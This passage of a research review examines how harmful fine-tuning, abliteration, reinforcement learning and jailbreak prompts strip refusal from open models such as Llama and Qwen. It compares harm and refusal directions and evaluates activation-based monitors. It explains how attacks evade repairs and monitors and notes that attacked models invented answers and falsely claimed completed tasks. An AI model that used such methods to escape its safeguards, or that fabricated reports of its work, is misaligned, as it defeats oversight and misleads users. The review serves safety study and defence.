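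Benign fine-tuning seems to make a milder version of the same change. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3-8B's activations along two directions before and after training it on ordinary instructions. One direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the other separated compliant from refusing answers. After training, activations on harmful requests had moved only slightly along the first direction but considerably further along the second, towards compliance. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

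### Harmful training in models that write code

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for malicious code. They trained low-rank adapters for 600 updates, far more than the few steps that Qi and colleagues had needed to remove refusal from Llama-2. The average ASR rose from 52% to 95%. (The original models were not very safe on these requests to start with.)

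Depending on the model, the combined probability of 22 common refusal phrases at the start of the answer was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 after it. The loss of refusal openings seen in Llama-2 therefore also occurs in newer models and with a different kind of request.

Tian and colleagues also report that the direction separating harmful from benign requests turned by an average of 54.4° (a cosine similarity of 0.58), and by as much as 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. This looks like a major change in how the models represent harm.

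The angle could also come mostly from a change in refusal, since the difference between harmful and benign requests mixes harm with refusal. As an invented example, suppose the harm part of this difference has length 1 and a perpendicular refusal part has length 1.4. If fine-tuning removes only the refusal part, the combined direction turns by arctan(1.4), or 54.5°, even though the representation of harm is unchanged.

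For three of the models, Tian and colleagues also trained a new probe on the activations of each fine-tuned version instead of reusing one from the original. In the late layers, these probes separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one.) The failing probes in Llama-2 may therefore have missed information that was still there in another direction.

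Tian and colleagues picked out neurons whose activation helped to identify harmful requests, and found that fine-tuning lowered the activation of 43.7% to 55.2% of them. About half would also have fallen if training had nudged every neuron up or down at random, so this is weaker evidence than their description of it as extensive suppression suggests.

They also confirm that a refusal opening doesn't guarantee a refusal. After training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code examples, they grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal:

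| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began to refuse, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 answers, 83 started as refusals and became harmful. As this would suggest, protecting the opening during training was ineffective. When Tian and colleagues kept the distribution of the first token close to the original, the ASR after harmful training still averaged 72%. It fell to 23% when they also trained the models on a complete refusal. In the earlier experiment with Llama-2, constraining the first five tokens kept the ASR at 4.6%. That constraint covered more of the answer, and the coding models trained for much longer, so their later tokens had more opportunity to change.

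The fine-tuned models complied with nearly every request for malicious code, yet they fully refused an average of 59% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 4% for the originals. Tian and colleagues do not explain this contrast. It may be an artefact of the judge or the training data. If it isn't, harmful training disrupted what triggers refusal in these models rather than just making refusal rarer.

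### Three attacks on the same two models

Kabir and Tiganj made the most direct comparison of ways to change the weights. They applied three attacks to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: abliteration, harmful supervised fine-tuning on 64 request-answer pairs, and reinforcement learning that used harmful requests but supplied no harmful answers. In the reinforcement learning attack, the model wrote several answers to each request, a judge model gave higher rewards to those that violated a safety policy more, and training made the better-rewarded answers more likely. All three attacks brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness score on two standard sets of requests.

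#### Capability and representations

The side effects differed enormously. The table shows the percentage score on tests of grade-school mathematics, programming and following instructions:

| Test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, programming | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, instructions | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
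| Llama, mathematics | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, programming | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama, instructions | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

Reinforcement learning did more harm than these rows show. It also lowered Llama's score on a test of truthful answers from 55.0 to 45.0, and its score on a test of social bias from 64.1 to 49.1.

To compare representations, Kabir and Tiganj ran the original and altered models on the same 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and computed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) at each layer:

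CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is the original model's activation for one prompt, minus that model's average activation. The same row of Y is the altered model's activation for the same prompt, minus its own average. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the prompts in the same way relative to one another, even if one arrangement is rotated or enlarged.

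The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in the later layers. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest change, which extended through all the layers. Abliteration was in between. In Qwen it resembled reinforcement learning until the deeper layers, but in Llama the representations began to diverge much earlier. A second measure, based on the distances between pairs of prompts, gave the same ranking.

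#### Self-audit and reflection

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the altered models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how seriously each request broke a safety policy, how firmly an assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance an answer would contain. The researchers read each rating from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model didn't have to write a well-formed reply.

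The models trained with reinforcement learning gave almost the same ratings as the original models, even for requests they would have answered. Supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered the ratings in both model families. Abliteration lowered them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

In a related test, the researchers added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering. This changed the average harmfulness score as follows:

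| Model | Plain request | With safety reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning preserves an awareness of harm that reflection can reactivate, while supervised fine-tuning destroys it and leaves the model unresponsive to reflection. Their Qwen results support this, but their Llama results don't, because the two models' scores fell by almost the same amount (2.4 points for the supervised model and 2.3 for the reinforcement-learned one).

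#### Putting the refusal direction back

The repair experiment is the closest to a direct test of the gate. Kabir and Tiganj took the refusal direction v from the original model and restored its strength in the altered one:

h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)v

Here, a is the altered model's projection onto v, a₀ is the original model's projection for the same prompt, and λ sets the strength of the repair. With λ = 1, the projection returns exactly to its original value, and everything perpendicular to v stays as the attack left it.

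This restored much of the refusal in the abliterated models, some in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and essentially none in the supervised models.

The repair was almost guaranteed to work after abliteration, because it puts back exactly what abliteration removed. The partial result for reinforcement learning is more informative. Those models kept a large part of the original projection and still complied, so either the later layers must respond to it less than before, or something else must outweigh it. This matches the row in the earlier toy example where the signal keeps its strength but has half the effect.

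The supervised models had lost more of the projection, and restoring it made no difference. The later layers may no longer respond to that direction, or the refusal signal may have moved to a different one. The models may also be too damaged overall to produce a proper refusal, even when the signal reaches the layers that would normally act on it.

#### Refusing less of everything

Reinforcement learning on eight examples from a single category of harm made the models comply across 16 categories, with an average harmfulness score of about 4.6. Training on privacy violations alone generalized less well to other categories. Models trained on different categories were also more similar to one another than to the original model. Both findings suggest that training changed compliance in general rather than how the models treat particular topics.

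The change extended beyond harmful requests. When asked about things that do not exist, the original Llama model invented information 16% of the time. This rose to 97% after reinforcement learning and 98% after supervised fine-tuning, but was only 12.5% after abliteration, which removes the refusal direction. Both kinds of training therefore nearly eliminated Llama's ability to decline for lack of knowledge, while abliteration preserved it. The models trained with reinforcement learning also claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing.

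Refusing harmful requests and admitting inability are still separable after the attack. Kabir and Tiganj trained the reinforcement-learned Llama model for another 50 steps, rewarding it for admitting when it couldn't do something. Its rate of invented answers fell to 2%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%.

### Is supervised fine-tuning really so destructive?

Kabir and Tiganj interpret these results as three kinds of failure: abliteration suppresses one feature, reinforcement learning redirects the model's behaviour but keeps the safety representations, and supervised fine-tuning causes broad changes that are hard to repair. The measurements do differ in this way, but the training method may not be the reason.

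Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning that was 100 times the rate for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁴ against 10⁻⁶). Their optimiser usually moves a weight by no more than roughly the learning rate at each step, so three supervised steps at the full rate could move a weight about as far as 300 steps of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the two runs were not matched, and that the larger drift may partly reflect the optimisation settings. They trained the supervised models for longer because stopping early left them noticeably less compliant, but the extra training reduced their capability. They did not repeat any run with a different random seed.

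Harmful supervised fine-tuning does not have to severely damage Llama-3.1-8B. When Tian and colleagues trained the model on harmful examples, its score on a programming test fell only from 37.2% to 31.1%, whereas Kabir and Tiganj's supervised model fell from 68.3% to zero on the same test. (The starting scores presumably differ because the test settings did.) Tian and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, while Kabir and Tiganj trained all the weights, which could account for much of the contrast.

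General damage could also explain the failed self-audit. Both supervised models' instruction-following scores had fallen by well over half. Such a model may answer any multiple-choice question poorly, and may fail to follow a request to reflect on safety because it follows instructions poorly in general. Asking it to rate something unrelated to harm would help to distinguish general damage from a loss of harm recognition. General damage could also explain the fall to 2.5 in Llama, if the longer prompt made the model's answers too confused to score as harmful.

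The three methods produce equally harmful models only on some tests. On a larger pool of harmful requests, the Llama models complied with 46% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after abliteration and 81% after reinforcement learning. The supervised Llama model complied least, even though it was the most damaged of the three.

The Qwen results are more convincing because that model kept most of its mathematics and programming ability, and restoring the refusal direction still failed. The comparison between reinforcement learning and abliteration is also fairly reliable, because neither damaged capability much. For supervised fine-tuning, the experiment shows that the attack can cause broad internal change, but not that it normally does.

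### A small change or a broad one?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, examined more closely how much of a supervised model still works. They trained adapters on 5 to 100 harmful examples in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three seeds. With 100 examples, refusal rates fell from above 90% to almost zero.

They first applied a probe from the original model to the fine-tuned one. It still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, but its old cut-off often no longer separated them. In an invented example, harmful prompts originally score 4, 5 and 6, harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, and the cut-off is 3. If training subtracts 4 from every score, the ranking stays perfect but all six prompts fall below the cut-off. One would expect such a shift if training had mainly moved the inputs to a gate, although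 the probe's cut-off isn't the model's own threshold for refusing.

Lee and colleagues then ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire activation with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the answer. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Replacing the activation at an early layer had little effect, but refusal returned quite abruptly beyond a certain depth, at about layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations from harmless prompts did not restore refusal, so the effect depended on what the activations contained.

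So the upper half of that network could still produce refusals given the right input. This complicates Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is hard to repair. They restored a single direction, while Lee and colleagues restored everything. Supervised fine-tuning may damage more of the refusal signal than one direction can carry but leave the later layers usable. However, a full replacement is an easier test to pass, because the original model may already have computed much of the refusal by layer 15.

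Protecting the layers where fine-tuning usually breaks refusal doesn't stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same 100 examples. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%, and the depth at which the original activations restored it moved up to layers 27 and 28. The other five models also stopped refusing when the researchers froze their equivalent layers. Refusal evidently doesn't depend on a gate in one fixed place, because training can break it at more than one point in the network and changes another point when the easiest one is frozen.

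The partly frozen models lost their standard refusals but kept some of their caution. In all six models, Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe than after an unrestricted attack. Across the six, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included an explicit legal or ethical warning.

The size of the change depended on the amount of training. Freezing the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B preserved refusal with ten harmful examples but no longer did with 25. In all six models, refusal returned at a deeper layer after training on 100 examples than after training on the smallest number that had removed it, which suggests that more training spreads the damage towards the output.

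Lee and colleagues found the same dependence in the weights. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size, where the u's and v's are vectors of length 1. In four models, removing just the two largest parts from each change restored refusal after a short fine-tuning run that trained only the attention weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training setup made this repair less effective, and an attacker who deliberately spread the change over more parts defeated it.

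Fine-tuning therefore looks most like a small change to a gate when the run is short, the examples are few and only some of the weights can change. Reinforcement learning with a very low learning rate looks similar. So does training an obedient identity into Llama-2, which leaves the harm signal almost unchanged. Larger updates to all the weights can cause broad rewiring, and Kabir and Tiganj's supervised Llama model is the extreme case. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning is probably between these. The later layers can still refuse when they receive the original activations, but the refusal direction has moved, and the model often stops refusing even when the opening of a refusal is supplied.

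The total distance the weights move may matter more than whether the model imitates harmful answers or receives rewards for its own. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of training after equally large changes to the weights, which none of these studies did.

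## Does the model still recognise harm after each attack?

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. Measuring the refusal direction can't show which happened, because that direction may mix harm with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured harm and refusal separately, under jailbreak prompts and then under harmful fine-tuning. They used three chat models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

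### Where to look for each signal

An activation at the last token of the user's instruction can encode the request, because the model has processed all of it by then. By the end of the chat template, the model has had a few more token positions to prepare its answer.

Zhao and colleagues first deleted the template tokens that follow the instruction. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The template evidently helps to produce refusals. (A prompt without it is also unlike anything in the chat training, which may account for part of the drop.)

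For a closer test, they used requests that the models had handled wrongly, since harm and refusal come apart there. Some were harmful requests that a model answered, and others were harmless requests that it refused. At each layer and position, they scored the activation h by its similarity to two averages:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

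At the end of the instruction, most of the harmful requests that the model answered scored above zero, and most of the harmless ones it refused scored below zero, so the score tracked whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template the signs were reversed, so the score tracked whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues call the first score, averaged over layers, the model's "belief" about harm. "Harm score" is a safer name, because it only measures similarity to two averages.

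Wording could explain part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the wording is the same at both positions. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words, and other XSTest questions went into the harmless average.

The *harmfulness direction* is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

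### Turning "No" into the harmless answer

If both directions cause refusals, refusal rates alone can't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply-inversion test*. After the request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. They told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that recognising harm leads to an affirmative word instead of a refusal.

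| Request | Change to the activations | Normal answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Often "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | Often "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly still "Certainly" |

These results are for Qwen2, and Llama-3's were similar. Adding the harmfulness direction changes what the model says about the request, while adding the refusal direction just makes the model favour a negative word, whatever the question.

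Zhao and colleagues applied the two interventions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. This difference might explain some of the contrast in the results, but two versions of the same signal would be unlikely to produce opposite answers.

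*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate recognition from refusal in a different way, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find a recognition direction, the researchers switched off the attention heads that matter most for refusal and looked for the direction that still separated harmful from harmless requests. To find a refusal direction, they measured how much more those heads change the activations for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and close to perpendicular in deep layers. The paper interprets this as recognition and refusal being linked in early layers and becoming independent in later ones.

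The early opposition may come from the construction. Let D be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations with the heads working, and D₀ the same difference with them off. The recognition direction is then roughly D₀, and the refusal direction is roughly D − D₀. Since D₀ enters the second expression with a minus sign, the two can point in opposite directions without any antagonism in the model. If D were simply half of D₀, for instance, the cosine similarity would be exactly −1. (Wu and colleagues fit classifiers to these differences instead of averaging them, so this is only approximate.)

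Their steering experiment is more informative. They added the recognition direction while the models processed 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama then gave 42% of the prompts a harmful interpretation, Mistral 74% and Qwen 96%. In those cases, Llama refused only 9.5% of the time and mostly produced harmful content with a warning, whereas Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time. Wu and colleagues claim that recognition can change without triggering refusal, but only Llama behaved that way. In the other two models, stronger recognition usually led to refusal, as it should after safety training.

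### Which prompts lower the harm signal?

Zhao and colleagues tested three classes of jailbreak prompt. Optimised suffixes and fixed templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes pushed the harm score below zero too, meaning the activations looked more like those for a harmless request.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found three distinct patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. They projected activations onto both directions at layer 27, where the two are nearly perpendicular:

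| Prompt | Harm signal, end of instruction | Refusal signal, end of template | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Request given to an invented persona | High | Low | High |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | Below zero | High | High |
| Request recast as code | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

Together with the results from Zhao and colleagues, this suggests a rough rule: attacks that add text around a request tend to leave the harm signal in place, while attacks that reword the request tend to lower it. That makes sense, since the model can judge a request only by its words. A low harm score after rewording may be partly correct rather than a failure of recognition, because the new version may ask for something milder.

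Chua and colleagues summarise successful jailbreaks as suppressing refusal, but they measured a high refusal signal for the rewriting attack, and the model still complied. Measurements that He and colleagues made of repeated rewriting suggest that a stronger push towards compliance could explain this, though Chua and colleagues didn't look for one.

The patterns were also less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B. Persona prompts and rewritten requests had moderate to high projections onto both directions, and only the requests recast as code looked harmless.

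#### Harm recognition during the answer

Chua and colleagues also looked for the harm signal in the model's answers. They ablated the refusal direction to get harmful answers, averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of these answers, and subtracted the average for harmless answers. Along the resulting direction, activations for answers to the persona and rewriting attacks were similar to those for other harmful answers. A harm signal appeared once the model was writing, even when the prompt had not produced one. They conclude that the model recognises what it is producing, but too late to stop it.

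It may be too strong to say the model "knows" its answer is harmful. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, and the direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so a model that only read the same answer in someone else's message would probably show the signal too. Chua and colleagues also took each measurement at the token where that group's signal peaked, which makes high values more likely. The experiment still shows that harmful content is detectable from the activations while the model writes it, which is enough for a monitor.

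#### Attention heads that stay active

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for attention heads that stay active during a successful attack. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction in a middle layer.

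In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads examined clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Under attack, 21 of these contributed less to the refusal direction, 17 contributed more, and the other 80 changed little. Most of the weakened heads were in the first few layers, and the strengthened ones were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

Yin and colleagues then returned to plain harmful requests and altered some of the vulnerable heads so that their output pushed against refusal. With eight heads altered, Llama-3 complied with 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Altering about 20 random heads in the same way produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. An attack could therefore succeed by disturbing a few early heads, although the experiment doesn't show that real attacks work only this way.

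The evidence that harm features survive is weaker. In Llama-2, the average strength of the heads' activity in later layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 under attack, a drop of 44%. The strengthened heads' extra activity came from the text that the attacker had added. That text raised their activity by about 1.5 standard deviations and lowered the weakened heads' activity by about the same amount, while the words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally. The strengthened heads may therefore be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak rather than to the harm in the request. Yin and colleagues also measured everything through the refusal direction, which isn't the best measure of harm recognition.

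### Training the two signals together

If some jailbreaks lower refusal and leave the harm signal high, training could try to make refusal follow harm. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a method for this that trains a low-rank adapter. Let p be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and q the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The loss at a chosen layer is

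- for a harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)
- for a harmless request: max(0, p) + max(0, q)

If a harmful request gives p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. The same kind of loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its output probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's. The software recomputes the directions every 200 steps as training changes the model.

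Despite the name, the formula does not make refusal depend on harm, because each term could fall to zero without the other. The harmfulness and refusal directions still became more similar in the trained layers, so some coupling seems to have emerged.

Chua and colleagues tested the method on four classes of jailbreak prompt. They report an average harmfulness score, rescaled to 0–100, which they call an attack success rate although it isn't a share of successful attacks. The score fell from 43.0 to 9.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusals of safe XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ordinary training on refusals to the same harmful requests lowered the harmfulness score to 15.7 in Llama and 25.7 in Qwen, but Llama then refused 23.9% of the safe questions and Qwen 33.9%.

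The coupling loss was responsible for only part of this. Refusal training and the term that protects harmless behaviour alone lowered Llama's average score on three of the attacks from 49.2 to 23.3. Adding the coupling loss lowered it to 12.0.

Requests rewritten as code remained a problem, with scores falling only from 35.0 to 29.0 in Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signal that such prompts produce, because the method can only strengthen a signal that already exists. It did better on Llama-3.1-70B, where the score for code fell from 68.8 to 24.2. However, the method did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. About 160 harmful training examples returned the defended Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, roughly the same number as for the model with ordinary refusal training.

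### What happens to the harm signal in fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harm scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

They also recomputed a direction at the end of the template, from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding this direction still made a model refuse harmless requests at a high rate, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. If fine-tuning had made harmful requests look like harmless ones at the end of the template, the difference between the averages would have been close to zero or unrelated to refusal.

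If the steered model was the fine-tuned one, the result is puzzling. That model answers harmful requests even though they already differ from harmless ones along this direction, yet adding the same difference to a harmless request makes it refuse. The added vector may act on more tokens than the natural signal does, and so be stronger overall. If the steered model was the original, the result shows only that the fine-tuned model still produces a signal that would make the original refuse. In either case, fine-tuning seems to have left much of the refusal signal in place but made it less effective.

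### Why do other studies find more damage?

These results seem to conflict with other work on fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful from benign requests rotated by an average of 54.4°, and Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered the models' own ratings of harm.

The conflict with Tian and colleagues comes partly from where they measured. They used the last token of the prompt, where refusal dominates according to Zhao and colleagues, so the harm signal at the end of the instruction may not have changed. The turned direction still overlaps with the original, so adding enough of it could still cause refusal. The new probes that Tian and colleagues trained could detect harm even at the last token, in models that complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests.

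#### The amount of training

The number of training examples can't fully explain the damage. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the harm score stayed level up to 400 examples, while in Kabir and Tiganj's, the model lost its stated judgement of harm with 64. How far the weights move may explain the damage better, since the reinforcement learning that left the ratings almost unchanged used a much lower learning rate.

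#### The training data

The answers in the training data may also matter. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from the original model, recorded its compliant answers, and trained on those instead of writing harmful answers or taking them from a dataset. The model could already produce this text once refusal was removed, so training had little else to change. Answers from another source also differ from the model's own in style and content, and learning to imitate them may change much more of the network.

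Reinforcement learning fits this explanation too, because there the model also learned from its own answers. But the data and the learning rate both changed in that comparison. Leong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the content of the examples can matter even when their number stays the same. Fine-tuning on harmful answers disrupted their harm probes, but fine-tuning on the same number of obedient-identity examples didn't.

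#### A readable signal and a stated judgement

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. After six models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues' original probes had AUCs between 0.750 and 0.995. These scores are weak evidence that the models still recognised harm, because the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.944 in three base models that had never had safety training, and a classifier that only counted the words in the prompts reached about 0.84. Much of what a probe detects may be the topic of the request, which a model needs to represent in order to answer it.

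To state a judgement, the model must not only have the relevant information but also understand the question and choose the right answer. General damage to the model can disrupt those steps while leaving the information readable. Such damage may explain why the supervised models failed the self-audit. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues report that pruning can impair a model's ability to generate harmful answers while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

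The difference between a readout and a judgement probably explains most of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the stated ratings also survived reinforcement learning. The supervised models lost theirs after much stronger training on answers from other sources. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment used the harm score and the recomputed direction, both readouts, so it would help to run the reply-inversion test on a series of fine-tuned models.

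### Can a monitor use the harm signal?

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a monitor called *Latent Guard*. It computes the two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, then flags any request whose score is above zero. This adds almost no computation, since the model has to process the request anyway. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. The table gives the share of requests that Latent Guard classified correctly, with Llama Guard's result in brackets:

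| Requests | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix attacks | 100.0% (100.0%) | 91.0% (99.2%) | 100.0% (97.8%) |
| Successful persuasion attacks | 41.6% (0.0%) | 65.0% (6.8%) | 75.0% (17.8%) |
| Successful template attacks | 100.0% (76.0%) | 100.0% (50.0%) | 53.5% (91.4%) |
| Harmful requests the model accepts | 93.9% (45.5%) | 59.3% (37.3%) | 54.6% (59.4%) |
| Harmless requests the model refuses | 100.0% (84.4%) | 78.5% (50.0%) | 91.6% (50.0%) |

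Latent Guard did better in most of these tests, including those on persuasion. It still missed between a quarter and more than half of the persuasion attacks, which is expected if persuasion sometimes lowers the harm signal.

The monitor did worse on text unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users, the Llama-2 version flagged 72.7% of unsafe messages but also 64.7% of safe ones. The average of the accuracy on safe messages and the accuracy on unsafe messages was between 54% and 58% for the three versions, compared with 70% for Llama Guard and 50% for guessing.

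The model represents different kinds of harm along different directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm. The corresponding refusal directions were more alike, averaging 0.89. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the reply-inversion test on hate, harassment and violence requests, subtracting the matching harmfulness direction turned every answer into "No", but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32%. A monitor built from a few kinds of harm can therefore miss others.

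Adding 50 examples of the relevant kind raised the Qwen2 version's detection rates on a set of texts that OpenAI had labelled for moderation from between 20% and 51%, depending on the category, to between 83% and 95%. These figures cover only unsafe texts, though, and a monitor given more harmful examples may also flag more safe texts.

Yin and colleagues' detector, which also needs no training, combines signals from many parts of the network. Its average score on ten test sets was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, slightly above the 0.880 of the best dedicated classifier they tested, but only 0.752 with Llama-2-7B. The score is the average of the F1 measures for harmful and harmless inputs, and 1 is perfect. These tests used models with their original weights, so they provide little evidence of how the detector would work after harmful fine-tuning.

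Zhao and colleagues argue that Latent Guard would survive fine-tuning because the harm score barely changes. That may be true for their own training runs, but Lee and colleagues found that a monitor can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and yet fail at its old cut-off. In 49 of their 72 measurements after training on 100 harmful examples, the original cut-off classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Flagging every prompt would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. Choosing a new cut-off from harmless prompts alone gave accuracies between 45% and 97% across four models. Recalibration therefore sometimes works well, but operators need to test the monitor on the fine-tuned model with harmful prompts too.

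A company that hosts fine-tuned models can monitor their activations for signs of harm whatever the customer has trained them to say, but a person who has the weight files can run the model without the monitor. For prefilling attacks on hosted models, reading the activations on the prompt is enough. Reading them during the answer could help detect rewritten requests that look harmless at first. This check can't start until the model has written some of the answer, so the host would need to hold back the first few dozen tokens until it is complete.

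## Is the harmful capability already there, or does fine-tuning build it?

A model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to answer it. If so, an attacker only has to stop the refusal, and a jailbreak prompt and a fine-tuning run should give access to the same ability. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, so it might also improve or damage that ability.

What an attacker gets from a model depends on two quantities:

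expected usefulness = P(the model complies) × (average quality of its answers when it complies)

The *gate hypothesis* is that safety training lowers the probability of compliance but leaves the harmful capability intact, so jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning both work by raising that probability again. The *rewiring hypothesis* is that fine-tuning also builds or damages the mechanisms that produce the answers, which changes their quality.

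In an invented example, a model complies 5% of the time with answers of quality 0.8, so its expected usefulness is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. An attack that only weakens refusal might raise compliance to 90% and usefulness to 0.72. If the attack also damages the model and quality falls to 0.3, usefulness is only 0.27, even though the model still complies 90% of the time.

| | Gate hypothesis | Rewiring hypothesis |
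|---|---|---|
| Speed of fine-tuning | A few examples are enough, even for difficult tasks | Building a missing ability takes more examples |
| Transfer across harm types | Training on one type releases the others | An ability built for one type may stay with that type |
| Answer quality | The same as from that model without refusal | Better or worse, depending on what training built or damaged |

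The speed of fine-tuning and the breadth of its effects seem to favour the gate hypothesis. Qi and colleagues undid refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, too few to teach the model much about the hundreds of other requests they tested. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, the effect of reinforcement learning on one category of harm spread to 16. Base models also answer most harmful requests before any safety training. But these results are better evidence of whether a model complies than of how good its answers are, and rewiring could transfer just as broadly if all kinds of harmful answer depend on the same weights.

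### Earlier evidence for a thin layer

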